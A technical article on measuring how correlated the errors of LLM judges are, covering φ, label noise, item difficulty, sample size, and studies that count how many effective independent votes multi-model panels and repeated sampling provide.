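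Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of reliability among human annotators, corrects for chance but has the same problem. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed share of disagreement and D_e is the share we would expect if we assigned the same verdicts to the cases at random. If both labels are equally common, the two independent judges have an alpha of 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64, even though their φ is 0.

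Alpha and φ can also rank tasks differently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports both measures for the same nine judges on three sets of language-inference questions. The set with the lowest mean φ (0.328) had the highest alpha (0.577), because the judges were more accurate there and so agreed on more correct answers. Someone using alpha to find the set with the most correlated errors would have chosen the wrong one.

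### When the gold labels are wrong

A wrong gold label marks every judge who gave the right answer as mistaken, all on the same case. Take two independent judges who are each wrong 10% of the time, and suppose that 5% of the labels on a two-label task are wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 have a wrong label. Both judges give the correct answer on about 40.5 of those and get marked wrong together. On the other 950 they make about 9.5 genuine shared errors. That adds up to 50 apparent shared errors, while each judge's apparent error rate is 14%, so we would expect only 19.6. The result is

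φ = (0.050 − 0.0196) / (0.14 × 0.86) = 0.25

Nothing links these judges except the labels, yet a φ of 0.25 would limit even an unlimited panel to four effective votes. The false correlation grows as the judges improve:

| True error rate of each judge | 2% of labels wrong | 5% of labels wrong | 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

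Ordinary labelling mistakes hardly affect the measured error correlation when judges are wrong 30% of the time, but when judges are wrong 5% of the time, such mistakes can account for a φ as high as the one measured among the nine judges. Old labelled sets therefore become less suitable for measuring error correlation as judges improve. When judges give scores, noise in the human rating also enters every judge's residual. If the rating is as noisy as the judges' scores, independent judges have a residual correlation of 0.5.

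A correction is possible if we know how often the labels are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover a single judge's true error rates from known human error rates, provided that the judge's mistakes and the human's are independent once the true answer is fixed. For two judges on a two-label task we can use the same assumption, plus the fact that labels have no influence on how often the judges disagree with each other:

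1. Correct each error rate: (0.14 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.10.
2. Take the judges' rate of disagreement, which is 0.18.
3. The share of cases on which both are truly wrong is half of what remains after subtracting the disagreement from the sum of the error rates: (0.10 + 0.10 − 0.18) / 2 = 0.01.

After correction, both judges are wrong on 1% of cases, the rate expected if their errors were independent, so the corrected φ is 0. The correction assumes that the annotator's errors are independent of the judges' errors. This is a strong assumption, because a case that misleads the judges may well mislead the annotator too. The gold label then matches the judges' shared error, so the error is not counted.

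To estimate how many labels are wrong, a more careful annotator can recheck a random sample of cases. Rechecking only the cases that every judge failed will find many of the bad labels, but it corrects only the label errors that lower the judges' measured accuracy and leaves those that raise it.

Some labels are nearly arbitrary without being mistakes. In one set of learner essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 46.8% of the average human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels and were rounded up. Judges that all chose the lower level would be counted as wrong together on those essays only because of the rounding. Rao and Callison-Burch reported unanimous and split labels separately, and acknowledge that label noise or a common offset could explain why their judges agreed with one another more than with people. A simple check is to switch the doubtful labels and recompute. Among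 the 3,000 language-inference items in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 28 had an exact tie for the most popular label among 100 annotators, and switching all 28 changed n_eff by at most 1.3%.

When people split 60–30–10 over three labels, it may be better not to treat any one label as the correct answer. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) subtract the whole human distribution from each judge's verdict, so that choosing the 30% label and choosing the 10% label count as different errors. Their 32 judges were worth about two votes by φ, but between 4.2 and 6.5 by a measure of how varied these errors were. Someone who needs the majority label should use φ, while a measure based on the distribution makes more sense when the panel is supposed to reflect how people are divided.

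### Easy cases, hard cases

Judges can also fail together because some cases are hard. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 5% of the easy half of the cases and 35% of the hard half, and that they err independently within each half. Overall, each is wrong 20% of the time. Both are wrong on (0.05² + 0.35²)/2 = 6.25% of cases, and

φ = (0.0625 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.14

Some researchers would call this correlation spurious. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the measured correlation can depend on whether the baseline accounts for differences in item difficulty. Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to analyse the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 451 models to a harder set. Each language model has an ability θ, and each item has an ease d and a sharpness a, which is how strongly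 the item separates able models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is Φ(aθ + d). They subtracted these probabilities from the actual results and correlated the differences across models. When every item had the same d, the models appeared strongly correlated. When d could vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

For choosing a panel size, the total φ is still the right one. A panel can't decline the hard cases, and its members will fail on them together whatever the reason. Three of the judges above have a majority that is right 85.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% if every case were equally hard. If we removed the effect of difficulty first, φ would be 0 and the panel would appear to have three effective votes. It has 2.34. (Neither half has an error rate above 50%, so a very large panel of these judges would still get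 almost everything right.)

The controlled figure instead shows whether two judges are alike. If their errors still overlap after controlling for difficulty, replacing one of them with an equally good judge from another family might help, but it will not help if the errors overlap only because the cases are hard.

The control for difficulty depends on how well difficulty is measured. Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models' own mistakes, which can hide correlated errors. When they repeated the analysis with OpenAI's models alone, the correlations became indistinguishable from noise, because the fit treated any question those models tended to miss as hard. As the researchers added other models, correlation among OpenAI's models emerged. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors. A panel of five or nine judges is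 far too small to provide its own measure of difficulty.

Using information from outside the panel is safer. For preferences between two answers, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) recommends having people rank several answers to each prompt, because judges do better when the two answers are further apart in the ranking. For classification, one option is to use disagreement among human annotators. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* sorts the cases into bands by human disagreement and shuffles each judge's errors within each band. This keeps each judge's error rate in every band and breaks any other link between judges. The mean φ averaged 0.060 over 10,000 shuffles, compared with 0.391 in the unshuffled data.

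So difficulty explained most of the correlation in one study and little of it in the other. The studies used different datasets and also defined difficulty differently. A question that people find easy and nearly all models get wrong counts as hard in Jo and colleagues' analysis and as a shared error in the nine-judge study. The nine-judge study's definition seems more useful to anyone who wants judges to stand in for people. But a few bands of human disagreement control for difficulty only coarsely, so the remaining 0.33 can't all be attributed to similarity between the models. Jo and colleagues advise choosing the acceptable baselines in advance, on theoretical grounds, and checking whether the conclusion holds under each of them.

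### How many cases

φ depends heavily on the number of shared errors, and accurate judges have few. Two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time will both be wrong on 2 or 3 cases in 1,000. If their φ is 0.4, they will both be wrong on 21 or 22. With 200 cases, the expected count is about 4, and a single case moves the estimate noticeably.

The next table uses the standard large-sample approximation for two judges with equal error rates and a true φ of 0.4.

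| Error rate of each judge | Shared errors per 1,000 cases | 95% interval with 200 cases | 95% interval with 1,000 cases | Cases needed for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 174 | ±0.14 | ±0.06 | 380 |
| 10% | 46 | ±0.21 | ±0.09 | 850 |
| 5% | 21.5 | ±0.28 | ±0.13 | 1,600 |

Klein and colleagues reached similar conclusions by simulation. Their interval for a single pair of judges was still about 0.2 wide at 400 cases, and they recommend at least 1,000 cases, with judge accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. When accuracy is close to 100%, small samples also tend to give values that are too low, because a judge that makes no errors in the sample has an error consistency of 0 with every other judge (and an undefined φ). The mean over a whole panel varies less than the value for any one pair. In the nine-judge study it stabilised at 200 to 300 cases, but those judges were wrong about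 a third of the time.

For real data, the usual way to get a 95% interval for φ and n_eff is the bootstrap. It draws 1,000 cases with replacement from the original 1,000, keeping all the judges' verdicts on each case together, and recomputes both figures. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results for each figure is its interval. Cases from the same document or prompt should be drawn as a group, since a judge that gets one wrong is likely to get the others wrong too. The interval allows for a different sample of cases from the same source, but not for different judges or a different task.

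Labelling more hard cases yields more errors to count, but the sample then no longer resembles the panel's work. Weighting the cases corrects for this. If hard cases had three times the usual chance of selection, each should count for a third as much in the 2×2 table.

### Which cases to label

Labels are usually the main cost, so the choice of which cases to label matters. Some cases on which the judges agree need labels, even if their shared answer looks correct, because on a two-label task all the shared errors are among these cases. When two judges disagree on such a task, exactly one of them is wrong. Labelling only the disagreements, a common choice, therefore leaves out every shared error and gives φ = −1 however alike the judges are.

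*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) addresses a related problem, estimating how well one judge's scores track human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets of the cases and computes how closely the judge's scores match those of other models in each subset, which needs no human labels. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value in the full pool. With budgets of 5 to 50 labels, the error of the estimate was 18.7% lower on average than with one random subset, and reaching a given accuracy took 32.5% fewer labels. However, the method beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, so its advantage is less dependable in a single use.

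Nobody appears to have tested this on φ between judges. It might work with the rate of agreement between candidates as the figure to match, but 50 labels would still be too few, because two judges who are each right 90% of the time, with a φ of 0.4, would both be wrong on only two or three of the 50 cases.

### Separate cases for choosing judges and for reporting φ

Suppose you have ten candidates, each wrong 10% of the time, and every pair has a true φ of 0.4. You measure all 45 pairs on 200 cases and keep the pair with the lowest φ. By the approximation above, individual estimates will typically be off by about 0.1 in either direction, and the lowest of the 45 will probably be near 0.2. That pair appears to provide 1.67 effective votes, but on new cases its φ will return to about 0.4 and it will provide about 1.43. Its low estimate was due to sampling error, since all the pairs have the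 same true φ.

Bootstrapping the same 200 cases does not fix this, because every resample draws on the same chance results. The remedy is to split the labelled set into a selection part and a test part before looking at any results. The selection part should be used to choose the judges, and also the prompts, panel size and voting rule, since tuning any of these to the cases used for measurement has a similar effect. The finished panel should then be run once on the test part, and the reported φ, n_eff and accuracy should come from that run. Cases that share a source document should stay on the same side of the split.

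Each part needs enough shared errors to estimate the correlation. For judges who are right 90% of the time, the table above implies that each part needs about 850 cases to measure φ for a single pair to within 0.1. A team with 300 labels in total can still compare candidates roughly, but small differences in φ between pairs are likely to be noise.

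## How many independent votes measured panels contain

Most measured panels contain between two and three effective votes, whether they have seven judges or 32. The most detailed measurement is in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Guneet Kohli of Apple published in May 2026. Later studies have applied the same formula to newer judges and other tasks. Researchers have also measured a cheaper substitute for a panel, asking one model the same question several times.

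### Nine judges on four tasks

Kohli's panel had two judges from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), two from Meta (Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout), and one each from five other families: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges graded 1,000 cases from each of four sets. In SNLI and MNLI (the source of the earlier worked example), the judge decides how one sentence relates to another. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the hypothesis that better explains what happened between two observations. A hundred people had labelled each case in these three sets, and their most common answer served as the gold label. In the fourth set, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

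| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel's accuracy varied by 20 points across the four sets, but its effective number of votes stayed close to two. The panel beat its best judge only on MNLI, by two cases in 1,000. On the other three sets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

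Kohli also computed the effective votes of every possible smaller panel on MNLI:

| Number of judges | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average panel | 1.45 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.96 | 2.03 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Best panel | 1.72 | 1.95 | 2.09 | 2.17 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.20 | 2.18 |

The average five-judge panel had 90% of the effective votes of the full nine-judge panel, and the last four judges added only 0.22 effective votes. The best five-judge panel had almost as many as all nine, but that figure is inflated because the panel was chosen from 126 possible panels using the same cases used to measure it.

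All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI cases, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. But a team that skips human review whenever such a panel is unanimous should expect about one in eleven of those verdicts to be wrong on this task.

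### What independent judges would have scored

The last row of the first table comes from a simulation. For the language-inference sets, it worked as follows:

1. Sort the cases into three bands by how much the human annotators disagreed.
2. For each judge and band, record how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is correct.
3. For each case, draw every judge's vote at random from its own record, without regard to the other judges' votes, and take the majority.
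4. Repeat 10,000 times and compute the average accuracy.

The simulated judges make the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, equally often, and find the same bands difficult, but they have nothing else in common. The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 22.0 points on MNLI, 14.0 on SNLI, 7.6 on AlphaNLI and 6.8 on RewardBench. Fitting the records on half of the MNLI cases and testing on the other half gave a gap of 21.9 points, so overfitting explains almost none of it.

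The average judge on the real panel was right on 67.5% of MNLI cases. Majority voting added 4.5 points to that accuracy, but would have added 26.5 points if the judges' errors had been independent.

Difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained 6.8% of the MNLI gap when split into three bands and 13.5% when split into ten. With ten bands, it explained about a third of the gap on one of the other sets.

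As a more realistic baseline than nine fully independent votes, Kohli simulated a human panel by drawing ten human labels at random for each case. This panel had 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. The labels for each case were drawn independently, so the panel fell short of ten effective votes only because some cases are harder for people to agree on than others. A fixed group of annotators with shared habits would have fewer effective votes. The language models had only about 40% to 60% as many effective votes as the simulated panel.

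### Changing the prompts, the members and the voting rule

Kohli reran the MNLI cases with a reworded prompt, with the labels in reverse order, and at a higher temperature, which makes a model's replies more random. Effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, effective votes fell to 1.94 and accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors, which is plausible, but the experiment did not examine the judges' reasoning.

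Dropping one judge at a time changed the effective number of votes by between −0.13 and +0.02, so no single judge caused the overlap in errors. Panel accuracy rose after six of the nine removals. The largest rise, 1.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6), came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its accuracy was average for the panel, but its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (φ = 0.60) and GPT-4o (φ = 0.52). The true effect of removing it is probably smaller than 1.3 points, because this was the largest of nine differences.

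Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families. The two OpenAI judges had a φ of 0.437 and the two Meta judges 0.435, against an average of 0.389 across families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven judges had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel. The comparison includes only two same-family pairs, so it is thin evidence about families in general. On RewardBench, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger (0.109).

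Kohli then tried three alternatives to majority voting. The first, Dawid–Skene (1979), estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without gold labels. The second weights judges by their accuracy, and the third chooses weights to reduce correlated error. Kohli tested the last two with five-fold cross-validation. Neither of the first two methods gained more than 0.8 points on any set, and Dawid–Skene lost 1.3 points on MNLI. The third gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

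Kohli concludes that the correlated judges are the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote, but weighting can improve accuracy more than this suggests. On SNLI, giving one judge all the weight would have raised accuracy from 77.7% to 84.2%, closing 46% of the gap to independent voting. The first two methods closed at most 11% on any set. Weighting by accuracy misses this gain because it gives even a clearly better judge only a slightly larger weight.

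### How far the nine-judge result goes

Kohli needed the gold labels to find out which judge was best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first on SNLI but third on MNLI, where its 68.3% was 3.7 points below the panel. Yang and colleagues also found that a different model led on each of their three pairwise datasets. A panel therefore protects a team without labelled cases from picking a poor judge, as in Verga and colleagues' tests. A team with labels should check whether one judge beats the panel before paying for nine judges.

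Some of the errors are also debatable. On the 51 MNLI cases that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35.3% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the gold label on 22 of the 51 cases, and 36 of the 51 came from the third of the set with the most human disagreement.

However, ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap. On the 179 cases where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The shared errors also leaned toward "contradiction". The panel wrongly gave that answer in 26 of the 51 cases, although it was the gold label for only 16.5% of the whole set. RewardBench, whose answers are more clear-cut, had the highest φ, though label errors may have inflated that figure because the judges were so accurate there.

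The formula also gives the MNLI panel a ceiling of 1/0.391, or about 2.56 effective votes. Kohli treats this as a limit on any panel of current models, but it holds only if new judges' errors are as correlated with those of the existing nine as the nine's are with one another. Adding a tenth judge with a similar error rate, but with errors uncorrelated with everyone else's, would give the panel 2.62 effective votes with equal weights and 3.18 with the weights that minimise the variance. Both figures are higher than the panel could reach by adding any number of judges like the first nine.

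### Newer judges and other tasks

Newer judges than Kohli's have not produced more effective votes on the same three language-inference sets. Li and colleagues ran 32 judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three sets, respectively.

Code allows a cleaner test because running a program shows whether it passes its tests. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) asked seven judges from seven companies to assess 3,241 solutions to programming problems without running them, and used the results of the full test suite as gold labels. Mean φ was 0.28, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. On a harder set of problems it was 0.26, which gives about 2.7. Seven judges from Kohli's panel averaged 2.09 effective votes on MNLI. Part of the overlap on MNLI may therefore come from its ambiguous labels, but judges share many errors even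 when the gold label is objective.

Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge with the result of running about a fifth of the tests. The number of effective votes did not measurably change (−0.04, interval −0.10 to +0.02), but the panel's accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The whole gain came from the 16.2% of cases that the judges had decided four to three, because changing one vote can't alter the result of any other case. The number of effective votes is an average over all cases, so it can stay the same when accuracy improves only in close votes.

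*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five judges, including some of the most recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna), compare pairs of chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena. One user had voted on each pair. The main test of correlation used the three cheaper judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the 2,351 pairs where all three expressed a preference, they all disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent.

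A single user's vote is a noisy gold label, though, and Han and Kim found signs that this noise accounts for part of the overlap. When they pooled the votes for each pair of chatbots, which averages out individual quirks, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs where users had a clear favourite. They also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which users agreed with only 60.6% of the unanimous verdicts from twelve judges. Without several votes per case, we can't tell how much of the disagreement reflects bias the judges share.

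The five-judge majority again failed to beat the best individual judges. Of the 36 pairs among nine chatbots, the majority ranked four differently from users, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked two differently. Rao and Callison-Burch got a similar result when they took the median of several judges' scores on seven rating tasks. The median did not clearly beat the most accurate judge on any task, even when they switched to more capable models.

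The main counterexample is *SynthAVE*, an Amazon paper by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026). They asked judges whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver", using seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges. Mean φ was 0.36, so the panel had about 2.6 effective votes, a similar number to Kohli's. But its majority vote was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one. An expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts found no errors.

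The team's method of making the gold labels favours the panel. A program generated the products with labels attached, and the team accepted a label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. On those products the panel is right by definition, and any judge that dissented counts as wrong. The audit also covered only accepted labels, so every unanimous verdict in it also matched the program's label. Going by the error rate the audit found across all accepted labels, the panel is wrongly scored as right on about 2% of products. Correcting for this would shrink its lead over the best judge. The lead would disappear only if that judge was right on about three quarters of those products, so the panel probably did beat it, but by less than three points.

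Two more studies found gains. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), six judges together scored about 0.85 at telling faulty clinical actions from sound ones, while the strongest single judge scored 0.81. *VoirDire* (2026), which proposes a method for calibrating and combining judges, reports that going from two judges to 20 raised accuracy by 5.5 to 10 points on six classification and preference tasks. Because the baseline was two judges, this result doesn't show that 20 judges beat the best single judge.

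A panel with few effective votes can therefore still beat its best member. The Amazon panel and Kohli's panel on AlphaNLI had nearly the same number of effective votes, but the Amazon panel did better than its best judge and Kohli's did worse. The outcome also depends on how much better the best judge is than the others and, as in the earlier three-judge examples, on how the errors cluster.

### Asking one model several times

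A model's replies vary from run to run, so a team with access to only one judge can run it several times and take the majority verdict. This removes some of the random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes on most runs.

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues repeatedly sampled Qwen3 models of several sizes and several releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges, at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial pairs of answers, the error correlation between runs of the same judge was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Five runs therefore gave at most 1.05 effective votes for a Qwen3 judge and 1.31 to 1.37 for a MiniMax judge.

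Adding votes hardly changed the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge, which was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The rise from one vote to five is only eight pairs out of 419, which could easily be chance. This judge is also a poor test of voting because it was right less than half the time. If its runs had been independent, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, by Condorcet's theorem. Using the next larger Qwen3 model helped far more, raising accuracy to 61.7% with a single vote.

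The comparison with theory covers more judges. When Yang and colleagues assumed independent runs, their predictions of majority accuracy were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on a second set, PandaLM. Predictions from the beta-binomial model, given each judge's accuracy and measured correlation, were typically off by 0.8 and 0.4 points. Mixed panels would be a harder test of the model, because their members differ in accuracy and in how closely they resemble one another.

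Yang and colleagues also built juries from different models and gave them all the same prompt. These juries were less accurate than independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been, so mixing models did not make the errors independent.

They also tried debate, in which two judges exchanged arguments for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen3 judge debated GLM-5.1, the final verdicts were 31.7 points more accurate than the first-round verdicts. But GLM-5.1 was right 90.0% of the time on its own, so the gain may not have come from the exchange of arguments. The program also counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and did not record how many there were, so some of the gain may have come from later replies being readable.

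*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) found somewhat lower correlations on a different task. Seven open models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, with ten runs per case at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows four of the models on the easier of two test sets. The columns for three and unlimited runs are extrapolated from the ten runs.

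| Model | Correlation between runs | Effective votes, 3 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.804 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| gemma-4-26B | 0.878 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.14 |

Qwen3-1.7B gained the most from repetition, but it was also the least accurate of the four. A low correlation between runs can mean that the judge is erratic. Correlations for the Qwen3 models were well below those on LLMBar at the same temperature, so panel designers need to measure correlation on the task at hand. Part of the difference may come from the method, since Zhang and Martinez computed the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers.

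In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted which version of a web page or product would win an A/B test. Sixteen votes from one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes, and taking eight votes from each of two models was no better than taking all sixteen from one.

Running the same judge several times can still help when its verdicts are erratic. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs was more accurate than the average single run, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it beat the best of the three. Turning off random sampling also makes a judge more consistent, but in that study it lowered accuracy. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran each question 50 times, found that returns diminish beyond about 20 runs.

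Changing the prompt between runs adds some variety, but less than changing the model. In Scarinci and colleagues' data, the same model under two prompts had an average φ of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for two different models. One model with three prompts averaged 89.9% accuracy, 1.9 points above a single judge. Three different models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, twice the gain for the same number of calls.

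## Do different model families make different mistakes?

Models from different families make slightly different mistakes. In recent measurements, the error correlation between two models from the same family is 0.02 to 0.14 higher than between models from different families. Mixing families therefore adds at most about a quarter of an effective vote to a panel of three. Judges also tend to favour outputs from their own family, and a mixed panel can balance those preferences against one another, a benefit that error correlation does not capture.

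### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues compared models on three datasets. The first two, from public leaderboards, contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM. In the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than random picking would produce.

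A regression then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement. The table's first two columns show the percentage-point change in agreement when both models err, and the last column shows the change in the correlation between residuals.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 | +0.02 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – | – |
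| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 | +0.09 |

The company effect on the CVs could be due to chance. On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as company. Company and architecture mattered more on Hugging Face, where many of the models are adaptations of a few published ones.

Using their similarity measure, CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The questions could explain this even if the models don't work more alike, because the few questions that accurate models still get wrong are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a wrong gold label. Whatever the cause, when the most accurate judges on a panel get the same question wrong, they are more likely to vote for the same wrong answer.

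### Newer models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured φ among 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One test set combined four older benchmarks that the best models nearly solve, and the other was the harder MMLU-Pro. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models from five families. Their main figures may not hold exactly for written verdicts, because they come from probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

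The last two columns apply the formula for effective votes to three judges.

| Test | φ, same family | φ, different families | Effective votes, one family | Effective votes, three families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| 15 models, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| 17 vision-language models | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| 15 open models, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.74 | 1.97 |
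| 15 open models, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 1.76 |

The gap of 0.047 in Kohli's nine-judge panel falls within this range. The gaps for the probes are probably overestimates, because two of the five families contributed only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Without them, the gaps shrank to 0.07 and 0.04. When Gorbett and colleagues also restricted the comparison to models of similar size, neither gap was distinguishable from chance.

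They also measured how often both models accepted the same false claim, which matters most when one model checks another. With the first type of probe, this happened on 9.8% of false claims for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the second, mixing families made it slightly more common (8.4% and 8.9%). A lower correlation helps so little because it is only one part of the overlap. For two judges with unequal error rates ε₁ and ε₂, the earlier formula for joint errors becomes

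P(both wrong) = ε₁ε₂ + φ√[ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)]

Two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong on 9.8% of cases if φ is 0.36, and on 8.2% if φ is 0.26. But if the judge from the other family is wrong 26% of the time, both are again wrong on 9.8% of cases, because its lower accuracy cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

On some tasks, even models from different companies make strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation probably comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

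### Why a company name is a weak guide to lineage

In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 made almost identical mistakes. Both were wrong on roughly 3,100 HELM questions, about 22% of the total, and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87%). Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. One may descend from the other, or the same model may have answered under both names, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

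In other cases, the link is public. Perplexity's Decider, a model made for classification and grading, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, its training code also uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label synthetic examples, though Perplexity does not say how many. A panel of the Decider, a Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna would have models from three companies, but the Decider has ties to the other two companies.

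Distillation can pass on mistakes in the same way, because the student learns the teacher's wrong answers along with its right ones. A developer may also use another company's model to rate answers during training, which teaches the new model that judge's preferences. Even companies that never use one another's models train on many of the same web pages, some of which now contain text written by other models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suspect that shared training data, similar training methods and possibly distillation explain why they found so little diversity among models from 20 providers.

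### Detecting common lineage

One approach is to look for unusual overlap in errors. *Hidden Clones* reports sorting the 17 vision-language models into eight groups using only their error correlations. The groups partly matched the real families, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This approach needs gold labels and enough errors to compare, and it can't distinguish a common ancestor from common training data.

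Tieman and Markou instead compare how models write, which needs no labels. They take two models' replies to the same prompt, x and y, and compress each one separately and then both joined together. If C is the compressed length, the distance between the replies is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose the two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If the joined text compresses to 600 bytes, the replies share a lot of structure and the distance is (600 − 400)/500 = 0.4. If it compresses to 850 bytes, the distance is 0.9. Length and choice of characters also affect the distance, so the researchers repeat the calculation after shuffling the bytes of each reply and keep only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions do not predict.

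They applied this to 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked the same models' answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Models that wrote less alike tended to share fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it shrank to −0.13 or −0.11 with better measures of meaning. The effect was modest but had some practical value. The 200 five-model panels that were most diverse by this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels.

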